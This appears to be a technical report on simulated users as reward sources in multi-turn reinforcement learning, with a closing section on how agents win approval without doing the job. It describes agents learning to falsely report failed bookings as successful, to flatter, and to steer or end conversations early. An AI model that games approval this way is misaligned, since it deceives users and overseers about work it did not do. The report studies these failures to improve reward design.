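# Simulated users as the source of reward in multi-turn reinforcement learning

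## The training loop and the two jobs of a simulated user

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. For a conversational agent, such as a help-desk assistant that answers customers and changes their bookings, each trial is a whole conversation, and somebody has to play the customer. People are too slow and expensive for the number of conversations that training takes. Recorded dialogues are a poor substitute because a recorded customer cannot respond to what the new agent writes. Developers therefore use a simulated user, a program that plays the customer and is now usually a second language model.

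The simulated user's basic job is to write the customer's next message. In some training set-ups it also grades the agent, and its rating, its thanks or its claim that the task is done becomes the reward. This report calls all such verdicts approval. Approval can differ from task quality, which is how well the agent served the customer's goal. An agent that raises its reward without raising task quality is reward hacking, and how easily this happens depends a lot on who or what computes the reward.

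### One conversation from start to finish

Suppose the agent works at an airline's help desk. Before the conversation starts, the training program gives the simulated user a hidden goal, a short text that the agent never sees. The goal might be to move a Boston flight from Tuesday to Thursday for no more than 100 dollars. The simulated user opens by saying only that it needs to change a flight. The agent asks for the booking reference, looks up the booking with a software tool, finds two Thursday flights and gives their prices. The simulated user turns down the one at 140 dollars and accepts the one at 80. The agent calls the tool that changes the booking and reports that the change has gone through. The simulated user then emits a stop signal, an agreed marker that ends the conversation and usually means success. A cap on the number of turns ends conversations that would otherwise continue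 without a stop signal.

A rollout is one complete training conversation. Each rollout receives a reward, which the training algorithm uses to update the agent. A single rollout provides little information, so the program runs several with the same hidden goal. The conversations diverge because the agent samples its words with some randomness, and the algorithm can compare them.

*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) describes a run of this kind on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service problems in which the agent has tools and a policy to follow. A frozen copy of the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one whose weights never change, plays the customer. The 8-billion-parameter agent trains on batches of 128 conversations, with 8 rollouts for each of 16 tasks. The simulated user in this run does not see the agent's tool calls or their raw results,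 so it learns about the booking only from what the agent writes. If the agent announced a change it never made, nothing the simulated user sees would contradict the claim.

### The loop in symbols

A survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, treats a user's reply in the same way as a web page that loads after a click: the agent acts, and the reply is the new state that it has to deal with. Seen from the agent, then, the simulated user is part of the environment. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, a project that trains simulated users for this purpose, write the two kinds of turn as

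$$y_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid H_t), \qquad x_{t+1} \sim u(\cdot \mid c, H_t, y_t).$$

Here $y_t$ is the agent's message at turn $t$, $\pi_\theta$ is the agent with its adjustable weights $\theta$, and $H_t$ is the conversation up to the latest user message $x_t$. The simulated user $u$ receives the same history, the agent's new message, and the hidden context $c$, which contains the goal. The agent cannot see $c$, and most of its work is finding out what $c$ contains.

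Multiplying the turns together gives the probability of a whole rollout $\tau$:

$$P_\theta(\tau \mid c) = u(x_1 \mid c)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid H_t)\; u(x_{t+1} \mid c, H_t, y_t).$$

Tool results add further factors of the same sort. Training looks for the weights that make the expected reward as high as possible, over tasks drawn from a collection $D$ and over the conversations that the agent and the simulated user produce together:

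$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\big[R(c,\tau)\big].$$

To improve $J$, the algorithm needs its slope with respect to $\theta$. Taking the logarithm of the product turns it into a sum, and differentiating removes every term that does not contain $\theta$. With a frozen simulated user, all of its terms disappear:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(c,\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid H_t)\Big].$$

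*Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* (Dhingra, Li and colleagues, 2016) used this derivation for a film-search agent. The derivation explains why a developer can train against a commercial model behind an API without access to its weights. The simulated user still affects the result, because it determines which conversations occur and may also supply $R$. Because $R$ enters the formula only as a number, a reward of 1 pushes the agent's weights equally hard whether the booking is correct or the customer wrongly believes it is.

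The simplification fails when the simulated user is trained too. *SimRec* (2026), a method for training recommendation agents, can be run with or without training the user. When an outside language model plays the user, only the agent's tokens enter the update. In self-play mode, one set of weights plays both roles, and training optimises both for successful recommendations. The risk in self-play is that the reward also rises if the simulated customer becomes easier to satisfy.

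### From rewards to an update

Most of the recent systems in this area use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each task it collects a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ and converts each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better that rollout did than its siblings. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give the formula as

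$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

*ATOD* (2026), which presents a method for training agents over many turns, explains that in conversations every token the agent wrote in rollout $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely, with a clipping rule that limits the effect of any one update. The advantage therefore doesn't separate the tokens that earned the reward from the rest. If a rollout scores well because the agent found the right flight, the agent's compliments to the user receive the same advantage as its search.

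Suppose the agent attempts the Boston change eight times, and a check of the booking shows that two attempts succeeded. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If the simulated user scores the attempts instead, and believes a confident false report at the end of one failed attempt, three attempts score 1. The mean is then 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.484, and the advantages are +1.29 and −0.77. The advantage of the attempt with the false report has risen from −0.58 to +1.29, while that of each real success has fallen from +1.73 to +1.29 because its reward is now closer to the mean.

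When ratings are graded, dividing by the standard deviation can give a small, arbitrary difference in scores as much influence as the difference between success and failure. Suppose seven rollouts get a satisfaction score of 0.70 and one gets 0.72. The rollout with 0.72 receives an advantage of +2.65, exactly what it would receive if it had scored 1 and the others 0. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division to remove an optimisation bias. In this example, the advantage would then be less than 0.02.

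If all eight rollouts get the same score, the numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the training update is exactly the spread within the group. They note that another variant, DAPO, discards groups with zero spread. An agent that always fails produces only such groups, which is one reason to train it on example conversations before reinforcement learning begins. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this warm start critical in *UserRL*, a framework of eight training environments with simulated users. They also found that giving different turns of a conversation different credit mattered less than how they scored the conversation as a whole.

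### Three places to put the scoring

None of the mathematics so far settles where $R$ comes from. Designs fall into three families.

In a coupled reward, the model that writes the simulated user's messages also produces the score after reading the agent's replies. RLVER, for example, turns the simulated user's emotion score into the reward. This design is appealing because the simulated user already has the hidden goal and the whole conversation in its context, and for a task such as comforting somebody, its reaction is close to what the developer cares about.

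A separate judge is another language model that reads the finished conversation and scores it without taking part. The developer can give it information that the simulated user lacks, such as the record of tool calls or a list of criteria.

A ground-truth check is code that computes the score from facts the agent's wording cannot change. For the airline, the code can compare the booking database after the conversation with the state a correct change would have produced. For other tasks, it can use a reference answer or a set of tests. Judges and ground-truth checks are both decoupled rewards, meaning that something other than the simulated user produces them.

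This classification is based on who does the scoring, but the field's history includes a clear counterexample to the idea that the danger lies in letting one program do both jobs.

### KB-InfoBot and the reward that no wording could raise

Dhingra and colleagues built KB-InfoBot, an agent that searches a database for a film based on the few facts a user remembers about it. The simulated user was a rule-based program. At the start of each training conversation, it picked a target film at random, along with a random subset of facts about the film that it would be able to supply. It opened by giving the agent some of these facts. At each turn, the agent could either ask for one more attribute, such as the director or the genre, or end the conversation by presenting a ranked list of films. If the agent asked for an attribute, the simulated user either gave the value or replied that it did not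 know.

The simulated user then supplied the reward. It looked for the target in the top $R = 5$ results, and if the film stood at rank $r$ the agent received

$$\max\big(0,\; 2(1 - (r-1)/R)\big),$$

which is 2 for first place, 1.6 for second and so on down to 0.4 for fifth. A failed search earned −1. Each turn cost 0.1, and a conversation that ran beyond ten turns counted as a failure. The numbers imply a sensible trade-off. Within the top five, moving the target up one place is worth 0.4, so another question pays for itself if it improves the expected rank by more than a quarter of a place.

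One program both played the customer and computed the reward, so by location the reward was as coupled to the simulated user as it could be. Yet the agent could not have raised its score through wording, mainly because the formula's only input was the rank of the hidden target. KB-InfoBot also had no free wording, since it answered in a small set of formal acts. Even if it could have added a paragraph of apologies and assurances to its list, the reward would have been the same. In the terms used above, the reward was a ground-truth check inside the simulated user.

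A reward is open to persuasion when the scorer reads the agent's text and can be swayed by it, whether the scorer is the simulated user or a separate program. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports a model that learned to exploit a separate judge, the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with overlong replies, needless reaffirmation and heavy politeness. That model was being trained to imitate human speakers, so the case is related to agent training but not an example of it. Guo and colleagues, who trained mostly on mathematics and code with no simulated user, say more generally that as training goes on, a reward assigned by a model becomes more open to exploitation than one computed by fixed rules. They used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in their final stage.

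However, a simulated user that scores conversations correctly can still be a poor model of real users. Dhingra and colleagues tested their system in simulation and with people on the same database. A version with fixed language understanding succeeded 80% of the time in simulation and 74% with real users. A version that learned everything from the reward, including language understanding, reached 83% in simulation but performed poorly with people, who used words outside the simulator's limited vocabulary. This is a mild form of simulator exploitation, in which a system learns habits that work on one particular simulated user and fail on others. It happened even though the reward was correct in every training conversation.

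In all but one of the environments that Qian and colleagues built, a language model writes the user's replies while rules decide whether the task is complete. KB-InfoBot has the same arrangement, but with a less fluent simulated user. The exception is PersuadeGym, where the agent has to change the user's mind. Persuasion has no verifiable answer, so PersuadeGym defines success as a change in the simulated user's attitude. The agent's text therefore has to be able to influence the scorer.

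### Why language models took over, and what went with the old simulators

Rule-based simulators needed new hand-written rules for each domain, and many exchanged formal acts with the agent instead of ordinary language. Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, used MultiWOZ, a collection of human dialogues that spans seven domains and 39 kinds of detail, such as price range or area. They judged its conversations too complex for hand-written rules, so they trained a neural simulated user on the dialogues instead. They kept the goal as a list of binary values, one for each detail, which switched off as the simulated user dealt with them. Code could therefore still check whether a conversation had succeeded, and one of the two rewards they tried was based on that success, minus a small penalty per turn.

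Their other reward graded single turns by rule. With it, the success rate in simulated conversations rose from 58% to 70% when only the agent learned, and to 73% when the simulated user learned too. Part of the additional gain could come from the simulated user becoming easier to serve. But the jointly trained agent also improved from 67% to 74% on a fixed set of human-written test dialogues, which don't involve a simulator.

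*Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) took the same approach further. It used a pretrained language model as the user, tracked which goals were unfinished, and gave a reward of 1 if the conversation met every goal and 0 otherwise. The success rate in simulation reached nearly 98%. Separate measures of fluency and coherence suggested that reinforcement learning might have made the replies worse, which the reward did not measure.

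A current language model can play an impatient traveller or a grieving friend without any of this machinery. It needs only a paragraph of instructions, and it can use open-ended language in a domain that nobody has modelled. One thing lost with the rules was reliable behaviour. Cheng and colleagues' simulator stopped when its list of goals was empty, but prompted language models have no such list. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) has to train its simulators to cover the goal they were given, and reports that some conversations never end.

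Realism also improved less than the fluent wording suggests. Phan and colleagues tested the same agent, built on GPT-5.5, with human and simulated customers on τ-bench. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people and in 82.4% to 84.4% when off-the-shelf frontier models played the customer. Models trained to be helpful assistants are also helpful when they play customers. They can be predictable too. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a method for generating agent tasks, describes agents that learn which phrasings get extra hints from them.

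For computing rewards, the most important thing lost is the explicit goal. KB-InfoBot's simulator held a row number in a database, so scoring took one comparison. The simulated user in *SimRec* receives a description of the need but never the identity of the target item, so it cannot leak the answer, but it also cannot compute a rank. Code cannot check whether a goal written as a paragraph of prose has been met. The developer must either build a checkable record of the outcome alongside the conversation, which takes work for every task, or ask a language model to judge how the conversation went, which takes one more line in the prompt.

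## Turning a simulated user's reactions into a reward

A designer can prompt the simulated user for one rating at the end of the conversation, a rating after every reply, or a score that rises and falls as the conversation goes on. Or the designer can ask for no rating and infer approval from what the simulated user does, such as declaring the task finished or thanking the agent.

### What each signal asks for and when it becomes final

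| Signal | What the designer asks the simulated user | What the score rests on | When the score is final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end | How satisfied are you, from 1 to 5? | The hidden goal and the whole conversation | Once, after the last message |
| Rating after every turn | The same question after each reply | The hidden goal and the conversation so far | Turn by turn, before the outcome is known |
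| Running emotion score | How far does this reply move your current score? | The hidden goal, the conversation so far and the previous score | At the last turn; until then it can still move |
| Completion claim or stop signal | Emit a marker when your goal is met | The hidden goal and the conversation so far | When the marker appears, or at the turn limit |
| Thanks or complaints | Nothing | The simulated user's messages, which a program or another model classifies | After the classification, usually of the last message |

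All five depend on what the agent wrote. In the airline example from τ-bench, the simulated user cannot see the tool calls, so a rating of 5 means the agent gave a satisfying account of the booking.

A simulated user that rates the whole conversation at the end can take later turns into account. If the agent promises a refund in its second message and withdraws the promise in its sixth, the final rating can reflect both. A rating of the second message alone stays in the record, even though it looks far too generous by the sixth. Per-turn ratings give the algorithm more feedback to learn from, but they can penalize useful honesty. If the agent accurately reports that the first Thursday flight costs 140 dollars, a customer with a 100-dollar limit may mark that turn down, even though the customer needed the information. Some simulators hide per-turn ratings from the agent, which is also an option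 with separate judges.

With a running emotion score, the model adjusts its previous score after each turn instead of rating each turn separately, so one bad turn also lowers the scores that follow.

Thanks are the easiest signal to collect and probably the least informative, because language models that play customers tend to be polite. If all eight rollouts in a group end with thanks, the group contributes nothing to training.

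### Stop signals and conversations that end badly

Code can easily detect a stop signal because it is a yes-or-no event, which makes it look safer, but simulated users are bad at ending conversations. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* reports that UserLM-8B, a simulator trained on real users' messages, can end a conversation before it has mentioned all its requirements, and that in other conversations the end marker never appears.

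Suppose that four of eight rollouts meet the customer's goal. In one of these four, the simulated user fails to emit the marker, and the conversation runs into the turn limit, which counts as a failure. In one of the other four, it emits the marker too early, which counts as a success. The rewards are four 1s and four 0s, so the advantages are +1 and −1, but two of the eight have the wrong sign. The average reward is 0.5, the same as the true success rate, so a plot of the average would not reveal the errors.

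The remedy in that study is to train the simulator itself with a termination reward. The simulator earns +0.2 for ending a conversation after covering every part of its task, −0.2 for ending sooner, and 0 for never ending. If there are no other rewards, the expected reward for ending, $0.2p - 0.2(1-p)$, is positive only when the probability $p$ of full coverage exceeds one half.

Such a simulator counts a part of the task as covered once the simulated user has mentioned it in its own messages, so the end marker shows only that the user has finished asking. An agent that answered every request with nonsense could still reach the marker. This makes it a poor reward for training agents, even if the simulator emits it reliably.

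The trained simulator, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. A valid conversation needed natural wording, at least 80% coverage and a proper ending. The other 53.8% failed at least one of these requirements, which is a lot for a purpose-built simulator.

### Combining ratings over turns

GRPO needs one number for each rollout, so a designer who collects ratings after every turn has to reduce them to a single reward. Suppose a simulated user rates three turns 2, 1 and 5 on a five-point scale. Using only the last rating gives a reward of 5, and averaging all three gives 2.67. The table compares this conversation with one whose ratings are steady and one with the same ratings in reverse order.

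| Rule | 2, 1, 5 | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last turn | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Mean | 2.67 | 4 | 2.67 |
| Sum | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Sum, each later turn discounted by a further factor of 0.8 | 6.00 | 9.76 | 7.08 |
| Last turn minus first turn | 3 | 0 | −3 |

The last-turn rule favours a strong finish, whatever the earlier ratings, while the mean favours steadiness. If a group contained only the first two conversations, the last-turn rule would give 2, 1, 5 an advantage of +1 and the steady conversation −1, and the mean would reverse the signs. The last-turn rule is fairer if the second rating was a 1 because the agent had to explain that the first flight was over budget, but the mean is fairer if the agent had insulted the customer.

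The rule for combining ratings also affects how long the agent keeps talking. If ratings are summed on a scale that starts at 1, every extra turn adds to the reward, so four turns rated 3 beat two turns rated 5. A mean doesn't reward every extra turn, but the agent can still raise it by adding turns rated above the current average. For example, a courteous extra turn rated 4 lifts the mean of 2, 1 and 5 from 2.67 to 3. Discounting favours satisfying the user early. If the reward is the last rating minus the first, the agent can increase it by starting badly.

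A running emotion score that supplies the reward at the end looks like the last-turn rule, but it behaves more like a sum. If the score starts at $e_0$ and turn $t$ changes it by $\Delta_t$, then, as long as it does not hit the top or bottom of its scale,

$$e_T = e_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t.$$

An insult that deducts 10 points lowers the final score by 10 unless later turns go better than they would have without the insult. Each pleasant turn can add points, so a longer conversation has more chances to reach a high score.

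### UserRL's eight environments and their scoring rules

The eight environments in *UserRL*, the framework introduced earlier, obtain their rewards in different ways. In seven of them, rules decide whether the task is complete, and in five of those seven, the rules take a language model's judgement as input.

| Environment | The agent's task | Who or what assigns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| IntentionGym | Ask about details missing from a vague request | A separate model call marks which missing details a question addresses; code turns the marks into points |
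| PersuadeGym | Change the user's mind about a claim | The call that writes the user's reply also states its new position |
| TurtleGym | Uncover the hidden twist in a story | A model call grades the explanation against weighted criteria |
| TelepathyGym | Guess what the user has in mind | A model call compares the guess with the hidden answer |
| FunctionGym | Work out a hidden rule for numbers | Code compares the answer with the correct number |
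| TravelGym | Find out preferences and choose bookings | A model call classifies the agent's questions; the environment checks the choices against an answer key |
| TauGym | Solve customer-service tasks with tools | The original τ-bench evaluation |
| SearchGym | Answer questions by searching the web | By default a model call compares the answer with a reference; exact matching is an option |

In Qian and colleagues' IntentionGym, the call that writes the user's reply never receives the list of missing details, so it can't leak them. A second call receives the list and decides which details the agent's question would bring out. The reward is 1.0 for an important detail, 0.7 for a medium one and 0.4 for a minor one, minus 0.2 for each additional detail in the same question. The deduction discourages the agent from asking about everything at once.

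PersuadeGym uses a single call to write the user's reply and then pick one of seven positions, from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree", without a reference answer. The reward is the number of steps the user moved towards disagreement, divided by six. Qian and colleagues call this exponential scaling, though the formula they give is linear. A move back towards agreement carries no penalty, so if the code compares each position with the previous one, an agent whose user moved back and then returned would be rewarded twice for the same steps.

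Oddly, GPT-4o scored 0.377 in PersuadeGym and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.425, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini and an untrained Qwen3-14B both scored 0.532. In TelepathyGym, where a model compares guesses with a hidden answer, GPT-4o scored 0.854 and GPT-4o-mini 0.049. PersuadeGym has only 42 test tasks, so some of its results may be noise, and persuading may be a different skill from reasoning. The simulated user's changes of position may also depend on something other than the quality of the argument.

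#### How the scoring rules compared

Qian and colleagues varied two choices separately. One was the score for the whole conversation. They compared a plain sum of the turn rewards $r_t$ with a discounted sum, which they call reward-to-go:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad R_{\text{r2g}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} 0.8^{\,t-1} r_t.$$

The other choice was how to share credit among the turns. "Equalised" credit gives every turn the same credit, as ordinary GRPO does. A second scheme gives each turn a discounted share of later rewards. A third maps turn rewards from the range 0–1 onto 0.5–1, so that a turn that earned nothing still gets half credit. A fourth, passing on the raw turn rewards, was dropped because training collapsed. This happened because a turn can be useful without earning a reward. In TelepathyGym, for example, a good yes-or-no question narrows down the answer but earns nothing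 by itself.

Equalised credit with the discounted score performed best. Averaged over the eight environments, the 8-billion-parameter agent scored 0.565 with this combination, compared with 0.508 with the plain sum. The 4-billion-parameter agent scored 0.527 and 0.466, respectively. With the discounted score, changing the credit scheme moved the average by at most 0.03 for the larger agent and 0.04 for the smaller. Each configuration has only a single figure, so the ranking of the credit schemes is less certain than the benefit of the discount.

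It is not obvious why discounting helps. In TravelGym, each question that the model classifies as being about the user's preferences earns 0.2, and the best available option earns 1.0. If the agent asks five such questions and then picks the best option, the questions together add 1.0 to the plain sum, and so does the choice. Under the discounted rule, the questions add 0.67 and the choice adds 0.33. This seems to reward questions too heavily, yet the 8B agent trained with the discounted rule scored better on its final choices, 0.573 against 0.505. Qian and colleagues argue that the discounted score better reflects the value of the intermediate steps that lead to a rewarded turn.

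The simulated user was Qwen3-32B in training and GPT-4o in testing. Using two models was largely a way to reduce cost, since one training run needs about four million requests, but it also means that the scores do not depend on a single model's habits. Five doctoral students then took the place of the simulated user in two of the environments. The 4B agent's score rose from 0.61 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with the students in TelepathyGym, and from 0.18 to 0.30 in TurtleGym. Part of the gain came from the students being easier users, since they gave hints where GPT-4o answered only yes, no or maybe.

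### RLVER and the simulator behind it

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, Tencent, July 2025) trained an agent to comfort people, using the simulated user's emotion score as almost the whole reward. The simulator came from SAGE, an earlier Tencent project that Zhang, Ma and colleagues built to rank chatbots by how they would make a person feel (*Sentient Agent as a Judge*, 2025).

Before a conversation starts, a language model receives a few character traits and three sample sentences and uses them to invent a persona with an age, a job, hobbies and a way of speaking. It then writes a background story about the persona's troubles, built around a hidden intention such as wanting sincere praise or wanting help to analyse what went wrong. The story also specifies which kinds of reply will raise or lower the character's emotion, so part of the scoring standard is set before the agent writes anything.

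After every reply from the agent, the simulator makes two calls. The first takes the persona, the story, the conversation and the current emotion score (0 to 100) as input. It analyses what the agent was trying to convey, whether that fits the hidden intention, and how the character would feel. It then outputs a change between −10 and +10, which the program adds to the score. The second call writes the user's next message in a mood that matches the new score. At 100, the instructions allow the character to thank the agent and say goodbye. If the score falls to about zero, the conversation ends in failure.

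The reward for the whole conversation is the final score divided by its maximum:

$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}.$$

The main text gives a limit of 10 turns, but the appendix gives 8. Each turn can change the score by at most 10 points, so eight turns can raise it by at most 80, and a single reply can bring it to the maximum only if the user is already nearly content.

Wang and colleagues wrote 500 training scenarios and 100 test scenarios covering eight hidden intentions, and used DeepSeek-V3 as the default simulated user for both sets. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model. They trained some versions with GRPO and others with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that compares a rollout's reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average. Some versions, which they call the thinking versions, had to write out their reasoning before each reply and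 got zero reward if they broke the format.

#### Results on the default simulator

The untrained agent scored 13.3 on the Sentient Benchmark, SAGE's set of emotional-support conversations, and 76% of its conversations ended with an emotion score below 10. PPO with thinking raised the benchmark score to 79.2 and cut that share to 9%. PPO without thinking reached 61.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model, scored 82.4. GRPO reached 72.0 with thinking and 68.3 without, but 77.7 appears elsewhere in the text for the version with thinking, so the gap between PPO and GRPO is uncertain.

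General abilities barely changed. The best version's score fell from 77.8 to 76.6 on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 70.4 to 68.6 on IFEval, a test of instruction following. It rose from 26.7 to 28.0 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

In a second test, the same kind of simulator made everyday small talk instead of asking for emotional support. The best version of the trained agent improved from 37.8 to 62.1, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3. The agent nearly matches a much larger model only on the kind of conversation it trained on.

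#### A stricter simulated user

Wang and colleagues also built a stricter simulated user, which revealed less about its needs and raised its score only when the agent addressed the hidden intention. When they gave both simulators the same replies, the default one responded positively to 52.4% of them and the strict one to 33.1%. They then trained PPO agents with each simulator and tested every agent on both simulators.

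| Agent | Score with the default user | Score with the strict user |
|---|---|---|
| With thinking, trained on the default user | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| With thinking, trained on the strict user | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Without thinking, trained on the default user | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Without thinking, trained on the strict user | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Training with the strict user produced worse agents on both tests, including the one with the strict user. The agent without thinking hardly improved on its starting score of 13.3. Wang and colleagues suggest that a strict user gives a weak agent too few positive reactions to learn from.

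The table is also the best evidence that RLVER taught the agent more than how to please a lenient user. If the agent had learned only that, it should have lost its lead when the user became strict. Its score fell by about 20 points but stayed above that of the agent trained with the strict user. However, both users followed the SAGE design, so they could miss the same problems.

### How well RLVER's claims hold up

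Wang and colleagues describe RLVER's emotion rewards as verifiable and deterministic. In mathematics or programming, a verifiable reward is usually one that can be checked against ground truth, but RLVER has no such check. Its score is verifiable in the sense that a model reaches it by a fixed series of reasoning steps, which a person can read afterwards and may notice a poor justification in.

Determinism is even less of a safeguard, because a scorer that is too generous and gives the same answer every time is consistently wrong. Predictability may also help an agent exploit a simulated user. *LOGIGEN* describes training one agent with a nearly deterministic user (sampling temperature 0.1) and another with a more varied user (temperature 1.0). The first agent earned higher rewards and earned them faster, but its performance dropped when a different model played the user, while the second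 agent's held up. This is only indirect evidence about RLVER, because the experiment varied what the user wrote and not how it assigned emotion scores, but it is a reason not to treat determinism as a protection.

#### The evidence that the emotion score means something

Wang and colleagues support the score by citing its strong correlation with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess the relationship between a counsellor and a client. Zhang and colleagues reported that correlation as 0.82. In their test, DeepSeek-V3 played the user and produced both the emotion scores and the character's inner thoughts. It then read those thoughts and answered the questionnaire instead of a human client. The correlation therefore shows that the model's scores agree with its own explanation of them, which is a useful check on consistency but weak evidence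 about how people would feel.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that SAGE ranks models quite differently from Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. They take this as a sign that SAGE measures a social skill that Arena misses. That may be right, but the rankings would also differ if SAGE mostly measured which kinds of conversation DeepSeek-V3 responds well to.

#### The same model as user and examiner

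The jump from 13.3 to 79.2 has a related problem, since DeepSeek-V3 played the user and gave the score in both training and testing. Any habit of the agent's that DeepSeek-V3 overrates would raise both the training reward and the benchmark score, even though the test scenarios were new and the agent had not memorised particular conversations.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a clearer idea of how large such an effect can be, though it didn't involve conversations with simulated users. It describes models trained on medical and scientific questions, with a language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. When the checker was GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, the scores it gave rose sharply during training, while the scores from a panel of reference models improved much less and then levelled off. A stronger checker, which agreed with the panel 92%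 of the time before training, narrowed the gap but did not close it. The size of RLVER's gap is unknown, but researchers could easily measure it by having another model, or preferably people, talk to the agent and score it.

#### What the length analysis leaves out

Wang and colleagues use a plot of reply length to argue that their agent did not hack the reward. A common way to hack a reward is to write longer replies because the scorer rates them higher. The thinking agent trained with PPO at first wrote shorter replies than the version without thinking, and its replies grew longer only after it was scoring higher. This is decent evidence that length was not the main reason for its higher scores, but it is not evidence against flattery, agreement or reassurance, which can all be brief.

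By Wang and colleagues' own counts, the agent used praise and deep empathy much more often as training went on, while it still rarely gave advice or analysed problems. They interpret this as the agent learning real empathy and giving up shallow solutions. That interpretation is questionable, because in 250 of the 500 training scenarios the simulated user's hidden intention is to get advice, to reflect on their own conduct or to have somebody analyse the situation. Yet the agent moved from about −4.5 to about +4.1 on the paper's scale, which runs from −5 (solution-oriented) to +5 (empathy-oriented).

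Perhaps empathy has to come first, and the conversations were too short for much else. The appendix suggests another explanation. It says the default user may respond well to general encouragement even when the reply does not address its goal, so an agent could score well by being warm when the character wanted a frank analysis. However, a language-model judge rated all the trained versions above the original on five abilities, including the quality of their suggestions, so the advice may have improved while remaining rare. Breaking the scores down by hidden intention, and asking an independent judge whether each intention was met, would help considerably in deciding between these explanations.

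#### Tests of the released models

In 66 of the 500 scenarios, the character believes it did nothing wrong and wants the agent to agree. Rewarding the agent for satisfying that character therefore rewards it for agreeing, whether or not the character was at fault.

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) examines whether such training makes models more willing to side with people who were at fault. The study compared released empathy-trained models, including RLVER's, with the models they started from. On a scale where 1 means endorsing everybody, endorsement by RLVER's GRPO version without thinking rose by 0.031 according to one judge model and 0.056 according to another. Endorsement by the PPO versions also rose under both judges. These effects are small, and the study's advance prediction that two particular models would both show the rise failed because one of them, MINT-4B, did not show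 it under one of the judges. MINT-4B was trained on an empathy reward from a third party instead of the simulated user. The source of the reward may therefore matter, but the released models also differ in their data and algorithms, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of letting the simulated user do the scoring.

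## How an agent can win approval without doing the job

An agent can learn to deceive a simulated user without anything like an intention to deceive. During training, it tries many replies. A few happen to win more approval from the simulated user than the work deserves, and the algorithm makes those replies more likely.

### Where approval comes from

Approval can rise for five reasons, and a developer wants to reinforce only the first, which is that the agent did the job. In the Boston example, the agent may have moved the flight to Thursday for 80 dollars, which pleased the simulated user. The second reason is that the simulated user is misinformed. The tool may have returned an error, but the agent wrote that the change had gone through, and the user believed it.

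Even a simulated user that knows the facts can judge them more generously in response to flattery or persuasion. An agent that has found only the 140-dollar flight might praise the customer's flexibility, or argue that a better departure time is worth the extra 40 dollars. Persuasion is sometimes legitimate, since a customer who learns that no Thursday flight costs less than 100 dollars may sensibly raise the limit. The rating alone doesn't show whether the customer had a good reason to accept the flight or was just won over by the agent.

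The agent may also steer the conversation toward an easier task, for instance by asking whether the customer really has to travel on Thursday, or by moving on to baggage rules, which it can explain without the tool. The conversation can also end before the customer notices a mistake. If the agent booked the wrong Thursday but gives a cheerful summary, the customer may send the stop signal before asking for the date.

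In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model whose booking tool failed without the simulated user seeing. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the trip was a good idea, or to keep asking for details as though it had never tried to book.

Simulated customers are helpful, which probably makes it easier for an agent to win approval without doing the job. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 human participants on the 165 tasks of τ-bench and finds that the simulators also lack realistic frustration. A frustrated customer who no longer trusts the agent is most likely to demand a confirmation number.

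### A booking tool that fails three times in ten

Suppose a booking tool fails in 30% of conversations, whatever the agent does. The simulated user gives an approval of 0.9 when it believes the booking worked and 0.2 when the agent tells it that the booking failed. An agent that always reports honestly earns, on average,

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69.$$

An agent that always claims success earns 0.90. Both make exactly the same number of bookings.

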